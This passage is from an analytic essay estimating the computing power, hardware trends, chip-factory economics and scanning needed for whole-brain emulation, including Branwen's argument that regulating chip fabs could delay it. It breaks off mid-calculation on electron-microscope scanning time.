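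Wenlian Lu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reached the neuron count of a full human brain with their Digital Brain. *On the path toward brain-scale simulations* (Wang and Aimone, 2024) describes the simulation as having 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, run on more than 14,000 graphics processors. To limit traffic, the processors exchanged spikes directly only within a local group. A bridge processor forwarded spikes bound for other groups.

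Wang and Aimone, brain-simulation researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, consider this the first network of its size to combine measured biological constraints with a cognitive task. The Fudan group fitted the model to brain scans of people at rest and during a visual task, then compared its activity with the scans, which is a stronger test than checking that the neurons fire at plausible rates. But Wang and Aimone accept that such experiments "paint the brain in broad strokes". Each small volume in a scan contains a great many neurons, so a model could match the scan while getting most of the individual neurons wrong.

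The paper calls the simulation times impressive but gives no real-time factor, so it is hard to judge how practical the model is. It describes running simulations much faster than real time as desirable, because many neurological conditions develop over weeks or months.

Wang and Aimone also estimate that the Digital Brain had about a tenth of the brain's synapses and used about a tenth of an exaflop, which suggests that an exascale machine could handle all of the brain's synapses. They assume that a brain has 10^15 synapses, but the Digital Brain's 47.8 trillion is closer to a twentieth of that. It is almost half of the 10^14 that Feng and colleagues use. The estimate also covers only arithmetic, not memory. Golosio and colleagues point out that the Digital Brain doesn't store information about individual synapses, which saves a great deal of memory but means it can't record how learning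 changes each one.

### What ran at Jülich

Golosio and colleagues, many of whom work at Jülich, wanted a human-scale network with every synapse stored in memory. They state that JUPITER could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. The largest network they ran had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, on 1,024 graphics processors of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo.

Leonardo's operators didn't allow larger runs, so Golosio and colleagues relied on estimates for larger networks. On a single node, four processes each built the share of the network that they would have held on a much larger machine, which let the group measure memory use and construction time without building the other shares. From these tests, the group estimated that the whole of Leonardo could hold a network of 35 trillion synapses, which would take about a minute and a half to construct. No spikes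 travelled between processes, so the tests don't show how fast the larger networks would run. The figure for JUPITER is less directly supported, because the group inferred it from the machine's specifications.

The projection is only just plausible. According to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026), JUPITER has 23,536 processors with 96 gigabytes of graphics memory each. That is enough for about 90 trillion synapses at the 25 bytes per synapse available on Leonardo. But each neuron in the Leonardo test had 11,250 incoming synapses, and at that density 90 trillion synapses would support only 8 billion neurons. A network of 20 billion neurons would have to be less densely connected than the one the group tested. The group estimates that Leonardo's 35 trillion synapses are about a tenth of the number in a human cortex, so 100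 trillion would also fall well short.

Press coverage blurred the difference between the run and the estimate. Tangermann reported that the team had shown that a network matching the human cortex could run on JUPITER. Markus Diesmann, who leads the work, told New Scientist that "large networks can do qualitatively different things than small ones", which explains why he wants a full-size run, but none appears to have happened by late 2026. The brain research in NVIDIA's *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like* is CytoNet, an AI model trained on images of 21 post-mortem brains to map how their cells are arranged, rather than to simulate spikes.

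### A mouse cortex in detail

In November 2025 a Japanese and American team presented the closest thing yet to what Markram had promised, though for a mouse. University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) describes a model of the whole mouse cortex, with 86 connected regions, on Fugaku. The Allen Institute in Seattle supplied measurements of cell types and the connections between regions. The model has 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, according to the team's paper, and ran on 145,728 of Fugaku's 158,976 nodes, according to Feng and colleagues.

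Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that the simulation modeled each neuron as a tree of hundreds of compartments. The full-scale run took at most 32 seconds for each second of brain activity. Even much smaller simulations at this level of detail often run thousands of times slower than real time.

The model leaves out a lot. The page for Neulite, the program that ran it, lists the neuron type as "perisomatic". In the Allen Institute's usage, this means that the voltage-controlled ion channels are concentrated around the cell body and the dendrites respond passively. According to Arkhipov, the model has no plasticity, so it can't learn. It also lacks neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole regions respond, and represents sensory input only crudely.

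The table compares the simulation with the others, including CerebroSim.

| Simulation | Year | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Neuron model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM on Dawn | 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.87 trillion | 5,500 | point |
| IBM on Sequoia | 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | 260 | point |
| RIKEN on Fugaku | 2022 | 45 billion | 35 trillion | 780 | point |
| Fudan Digital Brain | 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 560 | point |
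| Jülich group on Leonardo | 2025 | 230 million | 2.59 trillion | 11,250 | point |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | 2,900 | hundreds of compartments |
| CerebroSim on LineShine | 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 1,160 | point |

IBM's 2012 record for the number of neurons still stands. The number of synapses has also hardly changed in fourteen years, and it is probably the better measure of size because synapses take up most of the memory. The models have become more biologically realistic, however. Except for the Jülich group's test network, which had random wiring, the later networks take their large-scale wiring from brain anatomy. The mouse model is also much more detailed than any of the others.

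### The price of detail

The mouse simulation gives a rough idea of how much hardware a human brain would need at the same level of detail. Nine million neurons on 145,728 nodes is about 62 neurons per node, so a human brain would take

86 billion neurons ÷ 62 neurons per node ≈ 1.4 billion nodes.

This is about 9,500 times the hardware the team used, or nearly 8,800 complete Fugakus, and the simulation would still run 32 times slower than a brain. Fugaku draws about 30 megawatts, so that many would need about 260 gigawatts, more than half of average US electricity consumption.

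The sum is misleading as a hardware requirement, mainly because the team spread the neurons so thinly for speed, not for lack of space. Each node finishes sooner if it has fewer neurons to update. Arkhipov told GeekWire that a macaque brain of 6 billion neurons could fit on Fugaku. At that density, about 38,000 neurons per node, a human brain would fit on 14 Fugakus. But each node would have about 600 times as much work to do. If the running time grew in proportion, one second of brain activity would take more than five hours to simulate, and a minute would take about two weeks. The number of Fugakus needed to simulate a human brain at this level of detail therefore ranges from 14 to thousands, depending on how fast the simulation has to run.

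The naive figure is also based on the assumption that every human neuron is like one from a mouse's cortex. Most of the brain's neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, which are tiny and have only a few short dendrites, so they would need far fewer compartments. The 16 billion neurons of the human cortex alone would take about 1,800 times the hardware of the mouse run. But human cortical neurons tend to be larger than those of a mouse, with more branches and synapses.

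Newer hardware would help, but it is hard to say how much. LineShine is five times as fast as Fugaku on Linpack, which would reduce 9,500 to about 1,900, but its much smaller lead on HPCG would leave almost 7,000. Feng and colleagues cite an estimate of 7.31 petaflops for the mouse simulation, less than 2 percent of Fugaku's Linpack speed, which suggests that the HPCG comparison may be more relevant. A detailed neuron needs much more arithmetic than a simple one, but with only 62 neurons on each node, the processors probably spent much of their time on communication and other overheads.

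The same estimate can be used to check the 2008 roadmap. Simulating one second of activity takes 32 seconds at 7.31 petaflops, which is about 2.3 × 10^17 operations for the whole model, or 2.6 × 10^10 per neuron. Simulating 86 billion neurons in real time would therefore take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which is between Sandberg and Bostrom's printed figure for level 5, 10^22, and the corrected 10^21. The agreement is partly luck, because Sandberg and Bostrom assumed about 10,000 compartments per neuron and the mouse model has hundreds, but it suggests that their figure for this level was roughly the right size.

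Performance also fails to keep pace as machines are added. *A Unified Intermediate Representation and Execution Architecture* (2026) reports tests of a new simulation program on networks of up to 860 million neurons, a hundredth of the number in a human brain, with 1,000 connections per neuron. As the neural network and the number of computers grew together, efficiency fell to 36 percent on one measure of running time and 53 percent on another. These were single runs on shared computers, and CerebroSim did much better with a specialised program on a faster computer network. But the mouse model's neurons would have to be spread over far more nodes than either program has used.

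The naive sum also leaves out the computing that the missing biology would require. Wang and Aimone say they can only speculate about how much that would be. They think that simulating neurons may eventually take more computing than simulating synapses, once models include learning and realistic dendrites, and that such models could need far more computing than today's conventional supercomputers offer. Given these demands, *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, a review from August 2026, argues that researchers will still need reduced models, which describe the average behaviour of many neurons, however powerful spiking simulations become.

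### Neuromorphic machines

Neuromorphic computers avoid some of this overhead by building neurons into the hardware, or at least designing it around spikes. SpiNNaker, at the University of Manchester, has a million simple processor cores and a communication network designed for very short messages. Its designers aimed to simulate a billion neurons in real time. Its best-known result, from 2019, is a much smaller real-time simulation of the cortex under about one square millimetre of surface, with some 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. Real-time speed matters more than size to researchers who want to connect a model to a robot or study slow learning.

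Intel's Hala Point, delivered to Sandia in 2024, has room for 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses and draws at most 2.6 kilowatts. It could hold about one eightieth of a human brain's neurons but only about one eight-hundredth of its synapses, and the results Intel announced with it were for AI workloads. DeepSouth, at Western Sydney University, is designed to perform 228 trillion synaptic operations a second. That would be enough for 100 trillion synapses to receive about two spikes a second each, which is why it is called brain-scale. The figure is a design capacity, not a result from a brain simulation.

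These machines are attractive because they are energy-efficient. *Programmable superconducting neuron with intrinsic in-memory computation and dual-timescale plasticity* (2026) lists the energy per synaptic operation as 11.3 nanojoules for SpiNNaker and 23.6 picojoules for Loihi, the predecessor of the chip in Hala Point. At 100 trillion operations a second, that is about 1.1 megawatts for SpiNNaker and 2.4 kilowatts for Loihi. LineShine draws 42 megawatts on Linpack. The comparison overstates the neuromorphic chips' advantage because it leaves out the thousands of extra chips needed to hold all the synapses and the energy needed to connect them.

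### Why the dates passed

Hardware limits alone ruled out simulating a human brain with neurons as detailed as Blue Brain's by either 2019 or 2023. No exascale machine existed in 2019. Frontier was available by 2023, but even JUPITER has only about as much total memory as Fugaku, counting its ordinary memory. By the macaque comparison, holding a human brain would take about 14 machines of that size, and they would need hours to simulate each second of brain activity. The exascale computer that the Human Brain Project wanted would have been too small for the project's original goal, even if it had arrived on time.

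Hardware is a much weaker explanation for the earlier failures. Fugaku was about 42 times as fast on the Linpack benchmark as Japan's K computer, the world's fastest in 2011. If the mouse simulation had slowed down in proportion, K would have taken about 22 minutes to simulate each second of activity, comparable to IBM's run on Sequoia. K also had ample memory, since the mouse cortex would need only a small fraction of what a macaque brain would need on Fugaku. Computers of the early 2010s could therefore probably have run a detailed simulation of a mouse's cortex, but nobody had the measurements or the software. The Allen Institute released its map of mouse connections in 2014 and began publishing its database of cell types in 2015. A rat brain is larger, but Blue Brain's 2015 model had less than a five-thousandth of its neurons, and computing speed alone can't explain such a wide gap.

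Slow computers held the research back indirectly, because a team has to run a model many times to find and correct its mistakes, and each simulated second took 22 minutes to compute. Faster machines would have helped Blue Brain improve its models, even where slow hardware did not keep it from reaching the next target.

The scientists who protested in 2014 thought the main obstacle was that neuroscientists didn't know enough about how the brain works for a detailed simulation to be worth building, and that no computer would change that. Markram thought simulation didn't have to wait, because it was a way to organise the data and find out what was missing. The mouse cortex simulation partly supports him, because its team has a working model to which it can add new measurements. But Arkhipov, one of its builders, sounded more like the protesters when he told GeekWire that adding learning, neuromodulators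 or sensory input requires "much more data than currently available", and that running a brain model on a supercomputer doesn't make it complete or accurate.

The RIKEN Center for Computational Science cites Igarashi's forecast that simulating a whole mouse brain will be feasible by 2030 and a non-human primate brain by 2040. He bases these dates on trends in both brain measurement and supercomputers. If both simulations succeed, he expects about ten times more computing power would be enough to simulate a human brain. The human simulation would then come more than twenty years after the date Markram gave in Oxford.

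## Whether the two milestones depend on continued hardware scaling

Igarashi's dates for simulating a mouse brain and then a primate brain assume that supercomputers will keep improving. In 2012 Gwern Branwen argued in *Slowing Moore’s Law* that this dependence gives governments a way to delay whole-brain emulation. His argument has four steps:

1. Brain emulation requires enormous computing power.
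2. Enormous computing power requires further progress in Moore's law.
3. Further progress requires mass production of cheap processors in ever more advanced chip factories (fabs), which are expensive and few.
4. Governments could regulate those factories, and could therefore delay brain emulation.

Exascale computing needed much better chips, which engineers have now built. Whether brain emulation needs further hardware scaling depends on the level of detail. Existing machines can run a brain-size network of simple spiking neurons, but a real-time model of the brain's electrical currents would need hundreds or thousands of times more computing power than the fastest supercomputer has.

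### What exascale needed

Frontier is 1,070 times as fast as Roadrunner, which is fourteen years older. That is ten doublings, of which about seven came from more operations per watt and about three from drawing more power. The split is similar for cost. Roadrunner cost about $100 million and Frontier about $600 million, so a factor of six came from the bigger budget and a factor of about 180 from more operations per dollar.

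Parallelism didn't add speed on top of these gains. With clock speeds stalled, it was simply the form that the extra speed took.

The growth in transistor density described by Moore's law explains only part of the efficiency gain. If density doubles every two years, it rises 128-fold in fourteen years. But at a fixed voltage, each doubling cuts the energy of a switching event by a factor of only 1.4, so seven doublings cut it by a factor of about 11. The remaining factor of about ten must have come from other sources, such as accelerators, stacked memory and small cuts in voltage.

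A buyer with more money could have had an exascale machine sooner. Operations per watt grew by about 41 percent a year, doubling every two years. A government willing to supply 100 megawatts instead of Frontier's 21 could therefore have reached an exaflop about four and a half years earlier, in late 2017, if it had also paid for nearly five times as many chips. But at Roadrunner's efficiency, the machine would have needed 2.3 gigawatts, so some improvement in efficiency was necessary on any realistic budget.

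### How far existing machines are from a brain

Branwen takes his range of computing requirements, 10^18 to 10^43 FLOP/s, from Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap. His footnote labels the lower figure a population model, but in the roadmap it is for spiking neurons. The table compares the roadmap's figures with LineShine's speed and with the 52 to 63 gigaflops per watt achieved by the exascale machines, excluding Aurora, which is much less efficient.

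| Level of detail | Processing (FLOP/s) | LineShines needed | Electricity needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network, as printed | 10^18 | 0.5 | 16–19 megawatts |
| Spiking network, corrected | 10^19 | 4.5 | 160–190 megawatts |
| Electrophysiology, corrected | 10^21 | 450 | 16–19 gigawatts |
| Electrophysiology, as printed | 10^22 | 4,500 | 160–190 gigawatts |
| Metabolism | 10^25 | 4.5 million | 160–190 terawatts |

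If simulating a brain takes 10^18 FLOP/s, regulating future chips would come too late. At 10^22 FLOP/s, one simulation would use more than a third as much electricity as the United States does on average, and at 10^25 it would use about fifty times as much as the whole world. Simulating single molecules, at 10^43 FLOP/s, would need the power output of more than 400,000 suns, so no plausible continuation of Moore's law would make it possible.

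The electricity figures are probably a little low, because TOP500's *Green500 June 2026* (2026) notes that larger machines tend to be slightly less efficient than smaller ones built from the same technology. JUPITER uses the same kind of hardware as KAIROS, the small French system that leads the efficiency ranking, and is about 330 times as fast, but it does 14 percent fewer operations per watt. If efficiency kept falling at that rate as machines grew, a machine of 10^22 FLOP/s would need about a quarter more power than the table shows.

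The table's figures are also for an emulation that runs in real time. One that ran a thousand times slower would need a thousandth of the processing, or 10^19 instead of 10^22. It would need the same amount of memory, but LineShine already has enough for the roadmap's electrophysiological model. So whether emulation at this level requires further scaling depends partly on whether a very slow emulation counts as reaching the milestone.

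### Two growth rates, 36 years apart

Getting from LineShine's speed to 10^22 FLOP/s takes

log₂(10^22 ÷ 2.198 × 10^18) ≈ 12.2 doublings.

In Sandberg and Bostrom's trend, supercomputer performance grows tenfold every 3.7 years, which means it doubles every 1.1 years. At that pace, the gap would close in 13 to 14 years. But the record for the fastest listed machine took 4.1 years to double, from Frontier's first exascale result in May 2022 to LineShine's debut in June 2026. At that slower pace, closing the gap would take about fifty years.

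The result depends heavily on which years the trend comes from:

| Source of the trend | Years per doubling | Reaches 10^21 FLOP/s | Reaches 10^22 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 projection | 1.1 | 2036 | 2040 |
| Fastest listed machine, 1993–2026 | 1.3 | 2038 | 2042 |
| Fastest listed machine, 2008–2026 | 1.6 | 2041 | 2046 |
| Fastest listed machine, 2020–2026 | 2.4 | 2048 | 2056 |
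| Fastest listed machine, 2022–2026 | 4.1 | 2063 | 2076 |

The 2022–2026 rate is the least reliable of these because it uses only two machines. It also depends on China's decision to submit LineShine, and The Next Platform (2025) notes that the country's national laboratories keep other machines off the list. If China had kept LineShine off the list too, El Capitan would still hold the record, the doubling time would be 5.7 years, and the wait for 10^22 FLOP/s would be about seventy years. But a five-exaflop machine in 2028 would shorten the doubling time since Frontier to under three years.

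The older trends have the opposite problem, because they include decades when clock speeds were still rising and budgets were growing from a low base. Matching the 1.1-year pace would require a machine of about 20 exaflops by late 2029, and there is little sign of one. I put little weight on any single row, but the last two fit recent conditions better than the first two.

All of these dates rest on another optimistic assumption, that a brain model would use a computer as efficiently as Linpack does. A model that reached a tenth of Linpack speed would need another 3.3 doublings. That adds less than four years at the fastest pace in the table and almost fourteen at the slowest.

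### How far money can replace better chips

If chips stopped improving, a buyer with enough money could still order more of them. El Capitan cost about $600 million, or roughly $330 million per exaflop. At that price, 10^21 FLOP/s would cost about $330 billion and 10^22 about $3.3 trillion, excluding power stations. A group of rich countries could afford the lower sum if they wanted an emulation enough. The higher sum would be about a tenth of annual US output.

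Chips would also get cheaper for a while. In Soft Machines' *Economics after Moore's Law*, the physicist Richard Jones explains that much of a chip's cost comes from paying off the factory that made it. Once the owner has written off the factory, making more chips costs little. Manufacturers would also no longer have to pay to develop the next generation.

Branwen expects such savings to run out quickly without new research, and the arithmetic is consistent with this. If paying off the factory and its research made up 90 percent of a chip's price, removing those costs entirely would make chips ten times cheaper. That one-time saving would replace 3.3 of the 12 missing doublings, and it wouldn't reduce the electricity bill. Money therefore substitutes well for scaling when a machine is a few doublings short, as an exascale computer was in 2017, but poorly when it is twelve short.

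### Why AI data centres are not a brain-scale computer

AI companies have already spent money on the scale that a detailed emulation would require. Epoch AI counts 15.8 million H100-equivalents across 96 sites, according to ITPro. Each performs about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so their combined peak is 1.6 × 10^22 operations a second, which exceeds the roadmap's printed figure for electrophysiology. Tom's Hardware gives a similar number, 15 million, as the capacity of the whole world. If the number covers only the largest known sites, as ITPro reports, the world total must be higher.

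Low precision is the main reason this capacity uses so much less power than the table above would suggest. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 15.8 million of them would use about 11 gigawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. A 64-bit machine with the same nominal speed would need more than 250 gigawatts at JUPITER's efficiency.

However, a detailed neuron model can't run entirely in 16-bit arithmetic. Its voltages change by tiny amounts at each time step, and the most common 16-bit format can represent numbers near 65 only in steps of about 0.06. If a neuron is at −65 millivolts and an input should raise it by 0.02 millivolts, the computer rounds the sum back to −65, and the input has no effect no matter how often it repeats. Programmers can reduce the problem by storing the difference from the resting voltage, or by rounding up or down at random so that errors cancel. The simplest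 solution is 32-bit arithmetic, which would probably be accurate enough for most of the model. An H100 peaks at about 67 teraflops at 32 bits, a fifteenth of its 16-bit speed. If the 15.8 million were all real H100s, their combined peak would fall to about 10^21 FLOP/s.

The 96 sites also belong to different owners and lie far apart. Light in an optical fibre travels about 20 kilometres in 0.1 milliseconds, the time step of an electrophysiological model. Neighbouring compartments of a neuron affect one another at every step, so each neuron would have to stay within one site. Spikes between brain regions could be sent farther because they take several milliseconds to arrive in a real brain, and a simulation running slower than real time would have even longer to deliver them. Distance would therefore not rule out splitting a simulated brain between two sites, but the connections between them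 would have to carry an enormous number of spikes.

A single large site is a more realistic candidate. If one company devoted a million H100s to a brain model, and the program ran at 2 percent of their 32-bit peak, it would sustain about 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. That efficiency is slightly better than the mouse cortex simulation achieved relative to Fugaku's Linpack speed. Each second of brain activity would take between 12 minutes and two hours to compute, depending on whether real-time simulation requires 10^21 or 10^22 FLOP/s. The chips would have 80 petabytes of memory, eight times the roadmap's requirement at this level. If each chip rented for $2 an hour, one simulated second would cost between $400,000 and $4 million.

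At that speed, a simulated day would take between two and twenty years, which is too slow for conversation but might be enough to test whether the model worked at all. This weakens the claim that a detailed emulation must wait for better chips, as long as someone would pay for a slow first attempt. The same argument does not apply to an emulation that can live and work at human speed.

Computing power for AI is also growing much faster than for scientific supercomputing. According to ITPro, Epoch AI estimated in February 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year, or doubling about every nine months. Much of this growth comes from higher spending, so it can't continue indefinitely without better chips. But ten more doublings at that rate would take less than eight years, while a 12-fold increase in spending alone would provide fewer than four doublings.

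### Are chips still improving?

Chips are getting denser, but more slowly. In Soft Machines' *Moore’s Law, past and future*, Jones measures the smallest area a transistor can occupy, by multiplying the spacing of its wires by the spacing of its gates. By this measure, density doubled every 2.2 years from 1994 to 2002. The pace eased slightly until 2009, and then a new design, the finFET, in which part of the transistor stands up from the surface like a fin, kept the trend going for another decade or so. More recently, TSMC has advertised only about 15 percent higher density for typical chips made with its 2-nanometre process than for the generation before. (The name "2-nanometre" is a marketing label, since no part of the transistor is that small.)

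The history of hardware scaling supports optimism that it will continue. Circuit density rose more than 30-million-fold over about fifty years, despite many predictions that the trend would end. The industry's technology roadmap projects that manufacturers will keep shrinking circuits until about 2028 and then stack them in layers. Stacking is plausible, since makers of flash memory already stack more than a hundred layers.

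Heat is the strongest reason for pessimism. Stacking a second layer of transistors doubles the number on the chip but does little to reduce the energy each one uses, so a chip already at its cooling limit would have to leave many of them idle or run them more slowly. Stacking memory on top of processors is more promising because it shortens the distance data travels.

The efficiency of the leading system in 64-bit arithmetic rose only 17 percent in the four years to June 2026, or about 4 percent a year. In June 2022 the most efficient system was a small test version of Frontier, at 62.7 gigaflops per watt. TOP500 (2026) lists KAIROS as the leader in June 2026, at 73.28. Running 10^22 FLOP/s on one gigawatt would require 10,000 gigaflops per watt, about 160 times JUPITER's efficiency. Reaching that would take 15 years at the 41 percent annual growth seen from Roadrunner to Frontier, but about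 130 years at 4 percent.

The slowdown has commercial as well as physical causes. AI companies buy most of the advanced chips, so chipmakers use the space on them for low-precision arithmetic units instead of 64-bit ones. If brain models could use low precision for most of their work, they would benefit from this change, and the outlook would be much better than these figures suggest. If they needed 64 bits throughout, they would require chip space that chipmakers have more incentive to use for AI, because AI companies spend far more on chips than brain researchers do.

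Price-performance has slowed too. El Capitan cost about as much as Frontier and arrived two and a half years later, but it is only 34 percent faster on Linpack, a gain of about 12 percent a year. In the fourteen years before Frontier, operations per dollar had grown by about 45 percent a year. This compares only two machines, and El Capitan's lead in mixed precision is larger, at 46 percent. But the slowdown is consistent with Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, which describes the most advanced processes, which used to make computing cheaper for everyone, as a premium product for buyers who can earn more from faster chips.

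Memory may be the tightest limit, since brain simulations spend much of their time accessing it. Ordinary computer memory stores each bit as a charge on a tiny capacitor. The capacitor is very hard to shrink because it must hold enough charge for the chip to detect, and the long fall in memory prices slowed sharply after about 2010. A brain model would benefit most from high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory used beside AI processors. Creative Strategies reports that customers have already claimed nearly all of the supply into 2028, so a laboratory that wanted a machine for brain simulation would have to outbid them or wait.

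### The cost of chip factories

Branwen lists the cost of an advanced factory as $1.5 billion in 1998, $3 billion in 2007 and $5 billion in 2010. One version of Moore's second law has this cost doubling every three years, and another has it doubling every four. From this trend, he thought a factory might cost $100 billion in the 2020s or 2030s. He also cites an estimate of more than $32 billion for a TSMC factory planned for 2028, which implies a doubling every 6.7 years since 2010, much slower than either version predicts.

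Higher factory costs don't by themselves make chips more expensive, because a newer factory can produce many more transistors. According to Chip History Center's *Rising Wafer Fab Costs and Moore's 2nd Law* (2003), the cost per transistor had kept falling as factories became more expensive. One of Branwen's readers objected that investors care about the return on their money, not the size of the investment. A $30 billion factory is a good investment if it sells $60 billion worth of chips.

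But returns depend on how large the market can grow, and this is the basis of the best-known economic argument for an end to Moore's law. Rupp and Selberherr (2010), in *The Economic Limit to Moore's Law*, suggested that economics would slow the growth in transistor counts some years before physics stopped it. In a 2011 version that Branwen quotes, they assume that nobody will spend more than a fixed share ε of the world's annual output on one factory. If factory costs start at C₀ and grow at rate a, and world output starts at W₀ and grows more slowly at rate b, costs reach the ceiling at

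t = ln(εW₀ ÷ C₀) ÷ (a − b).

After that, factory costs can grow only as fast as the world economy, and transistor counts also grow more slowly. In the model, the first signs of a slowdown appear in 2015 if ε is 0.01 percent and around 2025 if it is 0.03 percent. Tripling the share therefore delays the slowdown by only about ten years, which implies that factory costs were outgrowing the world economy by about 11 percent a year.

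World output is now about $115 trillion, so the two ceilings are about $12 billion and $35 billion. Chipmakers have far exceeded the lower one. The $32 billion estimate for 2028 is close to the higher one, and density growth slowed at around the time that ceiling implies. The match is suggestive, but physical limits could explain the slowdown just as well, and the theory doesn't determine the value of ε. Rupp and Selberherr knew that companies could postpone the limit by sharing the cost of factories. AI has had a similar effect by giving chipmakers customers who will pay far more for the best chips.

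Other economic forecasts have proved at least partly wrong. Evertiq's *Is Moore's Law becoming academic?* (2009) reports that Len Jelinek of the research firm iSuppli predicted equipment would become too expensive for mass production at 18 to 20 nanometres. Manufacturers have since sold several more advanced generations of chips. But Jelinek was right that fewer companies would be able to afford the equipment. Branwen cites a count of 20 manufacturers of 130-nanometre chips, which date from around 2001, and only five at 20 to 22 nanometres. Today only TSMC, Samsung and Intel make the most advanced processors, and all three buy their most important machines from one Dutch supplier, ASML.

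Branwen's third step is therefore the best supported of the four. He argues that the concentration will last because manufacturers learn by producing in volume, so a company with many small factories would have higher costs and more defects than one with a few huge ones. A reader added that concentration could end Moore's law without any regulation, because a company with no rivals would have little reason to build a better factory.

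### What the Thai floods did to disk prices

In October 2011, floods hit factories in a Thai manufacturing hub that had about a quarter of the world's hard-disk production capacity. Branwen treats this as a natural experiment in what happens when a concentrated industry loses production. In March 2011 he had bought a 1.5-terabyte disk for $51. He expected disk prices to halve every year, so about $50 should have bought 3 terabytes by March 2012. Instead, a 1.5-terabyte disk cost $100. He estimated the floods had set progress back two years.

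A reader objected that a temporary shortage says nothing about the cost of making disks. Research had continued during the floods, so prices in 2013 should return to the old trend. By the yearly halving that Branwen assumed, a dollar would then have bought almost 120 gigabytes in March 2013. It actually bought 22, less than it had two years earlier. Branwen's own predictions were more cautious, because he assumed that prices would resume their fall from the higher level without catching up. They were still too optimistic:

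| Date | Predicted gigabytes per dollar | Actual gigabytes per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | 26.6 | 22.3 |
| August 2013 | 40.0 | 23.3 |
| March 2014 | 53.6 | 30.0 |
| August 2014 | 79.0 | 33.0 |

Part of the error was that disk prices had been falling much more slowly than Branwen thought, even before the floods. The cost per gigabyte at the backup company Backblaze, whose figures he quotes, fell by 45 percent between January 2009 and January 2011, or one halving every 2.3 years. It then rose from 4 cents to as much as 6, and returned to 4 cents in September 2013, two years after the low point. Between 2015 and 2017 it fell by only 26 percent, or one halving every 4.6 years.

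The floods probably caused the price spike and the two lost years, but they do not explain the slow progress in 2017 well. By then the industry had merged into three companies, which weakened competition. Customers were buying tablets and laptops that did not use large disks, and manufacturers were struggling to fit more data onto each disk surface. The lasting effect of a 1993 fire at a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Japan is also unclear. The fire cut off most of the world's supply of a resin used in memory chips, and chip prices jumped within weeks. The industry found other resins within a week, but the shortage lasted until the end of 1995. An analyst whom Branwen quotes attributes its length to other causes.

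These cases support a modest version of Branwen's claim. Losing concentrated production can set an industry back a year or two, with no guarantee that it will catch up. Two years is short compared with the 36 years between the earliest and latest dates for 10^22 FLOP/s. A government would have to hold back production for decades to delay an electrophysiological emulation by decades.

### Could governments regulate the factories?

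Branwen quotes the computer scientist Anthony Berglas, who had already proposed a moratorium on faster computers. Berglas reasoned that a small team could write an intelligent program anywhere, but that making advanced chips takes large investments and many kinds of specialist, so governments could control chips much as they control nuclear fuel. He later stopped believing that restricting hardware would work.

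Branwen develops the nuclear comparison by noting that many experts in the 1940s expected nuclear weapons to spread to most countries, but only a handful ever built them. Branwen argues that continuing Moore's law is harder than building a first bomb, since a country has to improve on the best existing technology every couple of years. A reader replied that Branwen had ignored incentives. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty served the interests of the five countries that already had the weapons, because it let them keep them. A limit on better chips would hurt every country that signed it, including the ones that make the chips, and each would gain by cheating. The reader thought agreements to cut carbon emissions were a better comparison.

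Branwen largely accepted this problem. He thought China was very unlikely to join such an agreement, because its government depends on economic growth and distrusts foreign restrictions. He also warned that more expensive computing would hurt poor countries most. He was asking whether a slowdown was feasible, and didn't claim to have shown that it would be desirable.

American export controls have since provided a partial test. In October 2022 the US restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. China still reached first place in the TOP500 with LineShine, which Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* describes as using domestically designed chips. Domestic design doesn't establish where the chips were made or with whose equipment. The controls may still have had an effect, since LineShine has no accelerators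 and ranks only fourth in mixed precision. They did not keep China from reaching exascale, but they are much weaker than a global limit would be, because they apply to one country and other countries can keep improving their hardware.

Even a global limit on new chip factories would leave existing chips in use and existing factories running. It could not delay a brain-size spiking network, which has already run, and it might not delay a slow electrophysiological model in a large AI data centre. It would most affect a real-time electrophysiological emulation and anything more detailed. To hold back the less demanding simulations, governments would have to regulate data centres as well as factories, by limiting how many chips anyone could gather in one place.

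## What emulation needs besides computing power

Limiting the supply of chips would delay brain emulation only if a lack of computing power were holding it back, and for now it mostly isn't. Even with unlimited computing power, nobody could yet emulate a human, a mouse or even the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose 302 neurons a home computer could easily handle. Emulating a brain also requires a detailed description of it, and nobody has a good enough description of any brain.

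Schons makes the same point about much older hardware in *Building Brains on a Computer*. A single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, enough for six worms. Schons, who led the work on the State of Brain Emulation report, thinks the main difficulty is getting the data to set each neuron's parameters. Researchers have to scan a brain finely enough to see its synapses, trace the wiring through the images, and work out how strongly and quickly each connection acts. They also need recordings of the brain's activity to fit the model and to check that it behaves like the original.

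### Scanning

The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that following them requires a resolution of 10 to 20 nanometres. Light microscopes can't normally resolve details smaller than about 200 nanometres, so most groups use electron microscopes. These groups preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice.

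At a resolution of 10 nanometres, a cubic millimetre contains 10^15 voxels (three-dimensional pixels), and a mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres. The fastest electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once and average at most about 200 million voxels a second, allowing for downtime. Twenty of them would therefore need

5 × 10^17 voxels ÷ (20 × 2 × 10^8 voxels per second) ≈ 1.25 × 10^8 seconds,

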